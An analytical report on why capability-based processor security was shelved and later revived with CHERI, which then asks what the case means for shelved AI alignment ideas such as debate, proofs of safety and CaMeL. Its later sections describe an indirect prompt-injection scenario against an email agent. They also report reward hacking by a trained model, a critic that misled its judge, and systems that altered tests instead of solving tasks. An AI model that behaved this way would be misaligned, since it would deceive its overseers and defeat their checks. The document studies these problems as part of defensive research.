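Most buyers in the 1970s and early 1980s did not have strangers sending hostile data to their computers. De Grandmaison dates the first documented buffer overflow to 1972 and describes such errors as a minor annoyance at the time. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues trace the history of catastrophic failures back at least to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself across the early internet. Intel had cancelled the 432 two years earlier.

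Levy's survey supports this. Of the systems he examined, only the System/38 provided revocation, and he suspected the other designers had been less concerned about security. He expected designers to take it more seriously as capability systems spread in business. Security did become a serious concern, but on conventional processors. The military was already willing to pay for security in the 1980s, but it wanted strict secrecy rules, and Boebert had argued that a capability machine could not enforce them.

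Weak demand fits the halt in capability hardware well, but it doesn't explain the 22 years between the Morris worm in 1988 and the start of CHERI in 2010. Woodruff (2025) quotes Ian Levy of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that buffer overflows "have not objectively gone down in the last 40 years" and that their impact had, if anything, grown. If the harm justified new hardware in 2010, it probably came close to doing so in 2000. Either the harm had to accumulate or something else delayed the revival. The System/38 provides little evidence about demand for security, because IBM designed it for transactions and databases, and customers could value it for those uses whether or not they worried about attackers.

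### A market that cannot see security

One possible obstacle is that demand for protection did not reach the people who design chips. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that insecurity is due at least as much to bad incentives as to missing technology. His opening example is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

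Processors have a similar problem. The maker pays for the extra circuits, while most of the losses from an attack fall on the computer's owner and on other people whose data it holds.

Buyers also find it hard to tell a secure product from an insecure one. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers first offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain for sale and the price falls to $1,000. A chip maker with better protection is in the same position as the owner of a good car.

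Companies that sell software platforms have a further reason to neglect security, because they compete for developers. Anderson argued that compulsory protection would make developers' work harder and so make a platform less valuable. A processor that stops a program as soon as it uses an invalid pointer does make their work harder, at least at first.

Anderson also showed why fixing bugs one at a time favours the attacker. In his example, a product has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds thousands, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 10%, but his figures imply 1%.) He suggested a single change that would remove many of the dangerous bugs at once. He had a new compiler in mind, but hardware that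 checks bounds would have the same effect.

Watson, Baldwin and colleagues apply this reasoning to memory safety. A vendor that adopts it has to take engineers away from features that customers have asked for, and customers have no agreed way to request protection or check that they have received it. Watson and colleagues compare today's security add-ons to the kits that drivers bought to correct badly designed cars before regulators required safer ones. A British government tender notice, DSIT's *Adoption of Cheri Technology II* (2025), similarly described a "pattern of underinvestment" by the private sector in memory safety.

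The theory is stronger than the evidence for it in this case. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues write only of a "potential market failure", and several of them have worked on CHERI or for companies with a stake in it. DSIT's notice, which sought a contractor for about £800,000 of work, gave no supporting figures. Some companies also do invest in memory safety. Google switched on bounds checks in its C++ library, which slowed programs by less than 1%, and Apple built memory tagging into its phones. Both companies control large platforms and are directly harmed when their products' reputations suffer.

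Market failure helps to explain why governments, and not chip makers, paid for the early work on CHERI. It is a poor explanation of why earlier work on capability hardware stopped, because customers could see that the 432 was slow. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, notes that the US National Research Council reported in 1991 on the Defense Department's concern that the market for security was not working. People were making the same complaint in 2025, so market failure does not explain when the work restarted either.

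### Standards as a remedy

Shared definitions might help if the trouble is partly a lack of information. Watson and colleagues call for standards that describe memory safety without favouring any technology, so a customer could ask for strong memory safety and accept either Rust or CHERI. They suggest graded levels of assurance, with different guidance for new and old software. Regulators, insurers and courts could then use the same terms. One of their sample rules would require strong memory safety in all network equipment shipped after 2034. Another would give data centres fifteen years to provide it in the software that separates government systems from those of other customers.

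The call has had some response. *Announcing the Release of “The Memory Safety Continuum”*, from the open-source security group OpenSSF, cites it as part of the background to the group's own framework.

Anderson's paper contains a warning for anyone writing such standards. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government evaluated the products it relied on. Later schemes let vendors choose and pay their evaluators, and vendors looked for the most lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases under Common Criteria, the international scheme, and found its approach unsatisfactory in all of them. A memory safety standard could be weakened in the same way. It would also do little about losses to third parties unless governments backed it with purchasing rules or legal liability.

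### Compilers, operating systems and prototyping chips

Unlike the CAP's designers, the CHERI team could build on existing software and chips. It extended FreeBSD, which dates from 1993, and the LLVM compiler tools, first released in 2003, and ran both on reconfigurable chips. By 2013, according to Woodruff's slides, the team had a tablet computer that ran its version of FreeBSD.

Reconfigurable chips saved the CHERI team a great deal of money. According to Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), an essay on how hardware shapes AI research, a next-generation chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. DARPA's entire contribution to CHERI by 2022, a little over $30 million, would have paid for about one such chip. The team instead tested its changes on reprogrammable hardware and revised its instruction set six times in the first seven years.

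The arrival of open compilers and cheap prototypes matches the date of the revival better than any other explanation on the list. The need for supporting software also fits the survival of the System/38, for which IBM supplied the compilers, operating system and database. It partly fits the earlier halt, because Intel lacked a good Ada compiler for the 432. But the match in dates is weak evidence because so much else changed between 1994 and 2010. Open compilers and cheap prototypes would also have helped any new processor design, so they do not explain why capabilities in particular came back.

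Some tools were still missing in 2026. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, write that CHERI's effect on performance remained understudied because designers had no simulator that modelled a processor's inner workings in enough detail. They adapted gem5, a widely used simulator, to fill this gap, and their version can boot CheriBSD.

### Patient public money

The tools also needed somebody to pay for years of work with no product at the end. SRI's final report on the founding project, *CRASH-worthy Trustworthy Systems Research and Development*, dates its sponsorship from 24 September 2010 to 30 September 2019. The team spent the last few years mainly transferring the technology to Arm. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Tag Archives*, a collection of posts by Cambridge security researchers, the laboratory hosted several Arm staff over multiple years. British programmes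 took over in 2019, and the current one runs until 2030, so public bodies will have supported CHERI for almost twenty years without a break.

Earlier projects had much less time. The Berkeley group lost its funding after about three years, when it could have begun to correct its mistakes. Hooker gives a comparable example from outside capability hardware, Thinking Machines, which built an unusual parallel computer in the 1980s and went bankrupt after its initial DARPA funding ran out.

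DARPA's decision is the most direct cause of the restart, but it does not explain why the agency asked for secure processors in 2010. Its programme was a response to insecure computers, so demand for security is still part of the explanation. Government funding also cannot guarantee that the revival will succeed. Faily observes that government promotion does not automatically lead to widespread adoption, and DSIT warned in its 2025 notice that the progress could become outdated.

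### The hardware lottery

Hooker says in her essay that an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example of a delay like this one is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications they required. Progress came in the 2000s, when researchers borrowed graphics chips made for video games. Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in 2012, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

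Existing software held back capability hardware, the reverse of Hooker's main example, in which existing hardware held back an idea about software. Her claim still covers this case, because she also describes "software lotteries", in which popular programming languages favour some lines of research over others.

She also argues that companies had little reason to risk an unusual design while general-purpose processors were improving quickly, because the next ordinary chip might outperform it. Those processors became roughly a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, a period that covers nearly the whole gap in capability hardware. The overlap is suggestive, but it does not show that any company avoided capabilities for this reason.

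Neural networks needed better hardware, but their central algorithms stayed much the same. Capabilities, by contrast, had to be redesigned to suit C, even though processors could already handle tagged pointers in 1978. The 432 was slow partly because of choices its designers made, so its failure was not only the bad luck that the word "lottery" suggests.

Hooker adds that success needs many conditions at once, so missing one is enough for failure. This is plausible, but almost any failure can be made to fit it. She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The System/38 is useful because it comes close to such a comparison, with similar pointers in the same years but different software.

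### Ranking the explanations

Three events cannot fully separate six explanations, several of which depend on each other. The order below reflects how well each one fits and how direct the evidence is:

| | Explanation | Stop in the 1980s | Restart in 2010 | Survival of System/38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | existing C and Unix software | in part: few successors to the 432 | the form, not the date | yes |
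| 2 | missing tools | in part | yes | yes |
| 3 | faulty or complex designs | yes, for Intel | in part | no |
| 4 | weak demand | yes | in part, but 22 years late | neutral |
| 5 | market failure | no | who paid, not when | neutral |
| 6 | hardware cost | in part | no | no |

Existing software ranks first because the evidence for it goes beyond dates. CHERI's designers said they kept C and Unix because of existing software, and capabilities lasted on the System/38, where C did not matter. Missing tools rank only slightly lower. The two causes were also linked, since the CHERI team could accommodate C only because it was free to alter a C compiler and a Unix system. The table leaves out public funding because that was how demand finally had an effect.

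New evidence could change the ranking of these explanations. If records from the 1990s showed that chip makers had studied tagged pointers and rejected them for the space they took up, hardware cost would rank higher. DARPA's planning papers might show that particular attacks led to the 2010 programme, which would strengthen the case for demand. An earlier capability processor that ran ordinary C well and still found no buyers would be strong evidence against the top-ranked explanation. If orders for CHERI chips rise sharply in the next few years once customers can specify memory safety in a contract, market failure should rank higher. If the chips still don't sell when the tools are mature and the standard is final, cost and weak demand will look more important.

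## What the case implies for shelved alignment ideas

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers and users intend. The field is young, but researchers have already shelved some of its ideas, meaning that work on them largely stopped although nobody had refuted them. Funders have to decide whether to support further work on these ideas. Capability hardware was shelved in the same sense for most of the time between the 432 and CHERI.

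The history of capability hardware suggests four questions to ask about a shelved alignment idea: whether anyone had finished it, whether it fits the technology now in use (as CHERI had to fit C and Unix), whether something it lacked has since appeared, and who would pay for it. Designers of security for AI agents cite the older work on capabilities. The researchers behind the other three ideas below do not compare them with capability hardware, so that comparison is this report's inference.

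### Agent foundations at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, including when it is part of the world it reasons about. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a programme that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote in December 2020 that this newer programme had "largely failed". He did not say this of agent foundations, which MIRI kept supporting with a small team it did not try to expand.

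In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, mainly because its leaders doubted that technical work would succeed in time unless governments slowed the development of AI. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also thought that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. MIRI still promised a larger research team in the update, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that technical research would continue. By early July MIRI had closed the agent foundations team, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) by abramdemski, who had lost his job with the team and was applying for grants. That December, MIRI (2024) was still supporting some alignment research.

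Of the four cases, agent foundations best fits the definition of a shelved idea, because its main sponsor stopped for lack of time rather than because the theory had failed. In other ways it is less like capability hardware. The CAP and the System 250 ran real programs, and Levy could record what had gone wrong with them. Agent foundations left theory but no working system from which to learn which parts mattered. It is also unclear how to apply a theory of ideal reasoners to a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules.

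One MIRI staff member, whose dissent appears in a footnote to the update, suggested a nearer-term use for MIRI's experience with agent foundations, which was to produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. The same person thought that in the longer term MIRI had most to offer through research rather than public communication.

### Debate and amplification

In 2018 researchers proposed two ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated to check directly. In amplification, a person splits a question into parts, AI assistants answer the parts, and a new system learns from the combined answers. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who won. The debaters narrow the dispute until it rests on a point simple enough for the judge to assess. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proved that debate could work for very hard problems, but their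 proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a serious flaw in debate. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that the honest one cannot find the false part, even if both know that one exists. This had already happened in experiments. A 2024 protocol avoided the flaw by giving up step-by-step narrowing, so a debater had to write out the whole argument in advance. The step-by-step form, which had made debate attractive, had no good answer to the flaw for about five years.

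*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought back the narrowing. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into parts. The other, Bob, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself, she can't show that Bob's low estimates are mistaken, and she loses. However, she can also lose with a correct argument if its conclusion depends on small differences in the probabilities.

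*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If her claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her.

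If Alice says that only 50 papers support her, one lie could decide the result, and Bob might have only a 1-in-50 chance of catching it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that a single lie could decide the result. It saves more judgements when each part of the argument has parts of its own. With three levels like the first example, Bob has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a lie, whereas checking everything would take 99³, or 970,299, judgements.

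Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a box that gives answers and reveals nothing else. All earlier theory on debate had made that assumption, so further progress needs a different one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that debate theory should put learning at its centre, because it is unclear how to train a system to find the right answers.

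Researchers have started to test debate on current models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained one of Google's Gemini models to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, a failure known as reward hacking. Its score from the judge rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic that attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

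| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| judge alone | 72.6% |
| judge and critic | 74.7% |
| checking against the known answers | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy was only two percentage points, but accuracy also held up as training went on. That matters more in practice, because on tasks without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training. The method required limiting the critic to 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments.

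Other results are mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by another group in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge. If the main finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) holds, experiments with AI judges may understate how much debate would help people.

Research on debate now has several sponsors. Google DeepMind employs some of the main researchers, and Irving did his part of the 2025 work at the UK AI Security Institute. Australia's industry department paid for *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

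### Proofs of safety

Engineers have long been able to prove that a small program meets its specification, as the developers of seL4 did in 2009. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes comparable guarantees for AI. Above some level of risk, developers would have to supply enough evidence to justify high confidence that a system is safe, much as builders of critical infrastructure do.

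The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, backed the approach with £59 million under Dalrymple's direction. In early 2024, it planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each proposed action against such guarantees.

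The plan changed within two years. Dalrymple cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI systems for the programme. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected AI companies to produce many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the competition into tools for writing and checking proofs. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

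The missing complement here was the labour to write proofs. An earlier DARPA programme had shown that formally verified software, including seL4, could withstand determined attackers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. But the effort scaled badly with program size. Ammann expects AI agents to do most of the proof writing, while a small trusted program checks the proofs.

Proofs are only partly applicable to neural networks. For a network that controls a power grid, a direct proof that it always keeps the grid stable may be infeasible. Engineers can instead look for a formula that measures how far the grid is from a safe state. If they can show that its value falls at every step, the grid must return to safety. An AI system can search for this formula, which is hard to find but much easier to check. The method requires an accurate mathematical model of the grid, and it cannot show what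 a large language model is trying to do when it writes software or advises a person.

ARIA's programme has therefore kept the tools but lost much of its original purpose, because the gatekeeper it dropped was close to the centre of the plan. CHERI also revived earlier capability designs in a reduced form, but it kept the unforgeable capability.

### CaMeL and capability security for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools for tasks such as reading files, sending email or buying goods. It often acts with all its user's authority while reading text that strangers wrote. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document, and the model may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It resembles Hardy's confused deputy, since the agent, like Tymshare's compiler, has authority from one person and takes directions from another.

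Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, proposed in 2023 to divide the agent between two models, one that plans the work and never sees untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text and has no tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a report and adds that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can change the address without changing the plan.

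Debenedetti's group designed a system called CaMeL to close the gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planning model turns the request into a short program, which might look like this:

```python
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes)
report  = read_file("quarterly report")
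send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

A special interpreter, not the model, runs the program:

1. It labels `notes` as coming from a file that other people can edit.
2. It gives the notes to the reading model, which returns an address.
3. It gives `address` the same label, because the address came from the notes.
4. Before it sends the email, it checks a policy. If the policy does not allow reports to go to addresses from that source, the interpreter refuses or asks the user.

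The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but these labels record where a piece of data came from and who may read it. They differ from capabilities in the CAP or CHERI because holding a label does not let a program use an object. They are closer to the secrecy classifications in Boebert's argument. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces them partly to research on information flow from 1977 and 1982.

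Other designs for agents are closer to the older meaning. In *AgentCap* (2026), a program outside the model checks each request to use a tool. If it approves the request, it issues a short-lived signed capability for one action on one resource, and a separate gateway checks that capability before passing the request on. *AgenticOS* (2026) lists KeyKOS, EROS, Capsicum and CHERI among its forerunners, and *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) cites Levy's 1984 survey.

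*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes it as treating the model as a black box, so it fits today's neural networks without needing access to their internals. It also depends on those networks, because the planning model has to write a correct program for each request.

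CaMeL has several known limits. Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and Willison worries that users who see too many requests for approval will agree to all of them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that CaMeL's guarantees do not carry over to a group of agents just because each agent uses it. Their extension restored the protection but made the agents somewhat less useful, with a smaller loss for stronger models. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks one action at a time, so it cannot easily enforce a rule such as "every security incident must eventually be closed". They added a check of the whole plan before it runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes further, with machine-checked proofs about the program that runs the agent.

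Google has adopted part of the idea. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that can veto an agent's actions and does not see unfiltered web content. Chrome's security team calls this design "inspired partially" by CaMeL. The separate model can make mistakes, so it does not offer the guarantee of a fixed rule. The team also planned to limit each task to two sets of websites, those the agent may read and those where it may also act. This is much like a capability list, but the first version tracked only the second set.

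CaMeL is more a security measure than a solution to alignment. It limits what a misled model can do but does not change the model's goals. Its policies can still block some harmful actions when the plan itself is bad, which would be useful if the planning model were misaligned.

### The four cases side by side

| | Finished before the revival? | Fits today's neural networks? | What has since appeared | Who pays |
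|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | no, theory only | unclear | little so far | MIRI closed its team |
| Debate | no, a serious flaw was known | yes | stronger models and new mathematics | Google DeepMind, British and Australian public bodies |
| Proofs of safety | for small programs | for software they write, less for the networks themselves | AI systems that help write proofs | ARIA |
| Capability security | yes | yes | agents that read strangers' text, models that write programs | Google, among others |

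Capability security already had working systems before anyone needed it for AI agents, and it was put into use fastest. CaMeL came two years after Willison's proposal, and Chrome's version followed within months. Agent foundations had the least to build on and found no comparable sponsor. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and commercial demand might explain the order as much as how complete each idea was. Google has an immediate reason to protect people who let an agent use their bank's website, while nobody yet sells a product that needs a theory of ideal reasoning.

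### Keeping ideas ready or funding what works now

Preserving an idea can take little work, and a good record of it saves time later. CHERI's designers could read Fabry's case for tags and the 1994 paper on guarded pointers. Debate theory benefited in a similar way when Li and colleagues built their protocol on a quantity that mathematicians had studied by 2016 for another purpose.

A reader interested in mind uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, commented on MIRI's strategy update. The reader argued that if governments paused AI development only briefly, a field could use the pause only if it already had trained researchers. The same argument applies to alignment theory. It fails if the pause is indefinite, because there would then be time to rebuild the field. Another reader replied that uploading was many decades away, so betting on it made little sense. Keeping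 a field ready is therefore worthwhile only if its remaining work could be done in the time available.

A paper may not be enough to preserve an idea. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how they had defined a stable argument, and that three of them found and corrected the mistake. If work had stopped after the first version, the field would have been left with a false result. Keeping a few people working on an idea costs more than keeping its papers, but those people can find such errors.

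A funder might instead pay only for methods that already work on current models. One reason is MIRI's view that theory would come too late. Another is that experiments expose faults that proofs leave out. For example, the proofs about debate take the judge's answers as given, so they could not have shown that a critic would win by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues found this only by training a model.

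ARIA's change of plan supports a position between the two. The agency stopped funding skills that AI companies were likely to develop anyway and moved the money to theory and tools. A funder could similarly divide a shelved idea, paying for clear definitions, a record of known faults and a few people who understand them. The expensive work could wait until the missing complement appeared. Funding on this scale would not have produced Morello, which needed tens of millions of pounds, but it would have preserved the knowledge that CHERI started from.

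### One case, chosen because it came back

Capability hardware stands out as an example because it returned, so its history can't be used to estimate how often shelved ideas revive. CHERI's history would look the same whether one shelved idea in two revived or one in two hundred, and nobody has counted the ideas from the same period that stayed shelved. Neural networks, Hooker's example of a delayed success, have the same problem as evidence, since people remember them because they succeeded.

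CHERI did not revive every idea from the earlier capability machines. It has neither Intel's hardware for allocating memory and checking the types of objects nor a single store for memory and files. To estimate fairly how often long-neglected ideas become useful again, somebody would need to list the ideas that researchers dropped in some past year, without regard to what happened next, and follow each one to the present. CHERI alone shows only that such a revival is possible.

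Memory safety also had no deadline. Buffer overflows did damage for decades, and protection that arrived in 2022 could still prevent the next one. If MIRI is right about the danger, alignment has a deadline, because a method that arrives after people have lost control of AI is useless. Many researchers do not share MIRI's expectation, and those who do disagree about the date. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks) was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, and one person said 52. These forecasts come from one unusually worried organisation, and faster progress since then may have shortened them.

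### An illustration of the wait

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that half of all shelved ideas revive within 40 years, as capability hardware did, and that the chance of revival is the same every year. An idea's chance of revival within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/40), or about 1.7% in the first year.

| Time available | Chance of revival |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% |
| 9 years (median in MIRI's poll) | 14% |
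| 10 years | 16% |
| 14.6 years (mean in the poll) | 22% |
| 52 years (longest forecast in the poll) | 59% |

By late 2026, three of the nine years in the median forecast had passed. On these assumptions, a particular idea has about a 10% chance of reviving by itself in the remaining six years, so anyone who expects a deadline within a decade should not count on it.

The assumptions are weak. The figure of 40 years comes from a single idea that was revived. If half of all shelved ideas are never revived, and the rest follow the same pattern, the chances of revival within five and ten years fall to 4% and 8%. The chance is also unlikely to be constant over time. CHERI began when open compilers, cheap prototypes and public money were all available, and a funder can supply some of those conditions. The example of debate shows that the wait can be far shorter than 40 years when an idea needs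 mathematics rather than a chip.

AI could also shorten the work that follows a restart. Counting from the beginning of 2010, CHERI took about 9.5 years of research before Arm began to specify Morello, and another 2.5 years to reach finished boards. Suppose AI had made the research five times faster but could not speed up the design and manufacture of the chip:

| Stage | Actual time | With faster research |
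|---|---|---|
| research | 9.5 years | 1.9 years |
| building the chip | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| total | 12 years | 4.4 years |

Speeding up research fivefold would speed up the whole project only 2.7 times, and even instant research would leave 2.5 years of other work. An alignment idea may not need a new chip, but it can still have slow steps, such as collecting human judgements or getting governments to agree on a gatekeeper.

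This saving comes after somebody has started work on the idea, so it does not shorten the 40-year wait. AI would also shorten the wait if it made old ideas easy enough to try in large numbers. If the median wait fell to eight years, the chance of revival would be 35% within five years and 58% within ten.

### Automated research as a way to restart ideas

The factor of five is an assumption, but AI systems have begun to do long technical tasks. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs without help. The testers estimated that the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The job suits automation unusually well because anyone can compare the new programs with the old ones.

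Some shelved ideas are much easier to hand to AI than others. Proofs of safety are the easiest, since a small program can check each proof and nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. People still have to specify what to prove. Ammann expects the risk of error to concentrate in those specifications and the assumptions behind them. ARIA is paying for tools that help people examine both.

Debate theory is harder to automate. A proof checker could have rejected the faulty theorem about stable arguments, but someone would still have had to judge whether the corrected definition described arguments that matter. Agent foundations is probably hardest, because much of the work is finding the right definitions. An AI system could produce hundreds of theories of ideal reasoning, but the few people able to tell good ones from bad would soon become the bottleneck.

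Debate might eventually help with that bottleneck. In the main example in Li and colleagues' paper, an AI agent carries out a research project and a second system looks for flaws in its work. Li and colleagues note that AI systems trained on programming tasks have sometimes changed the tests instead of solving the problem. A system that did the same in alignment research could produce a convincing case for a method that does not work. One of the open questions Ammann lists for the programme is how reliable the AI systems doing the work will be, including whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
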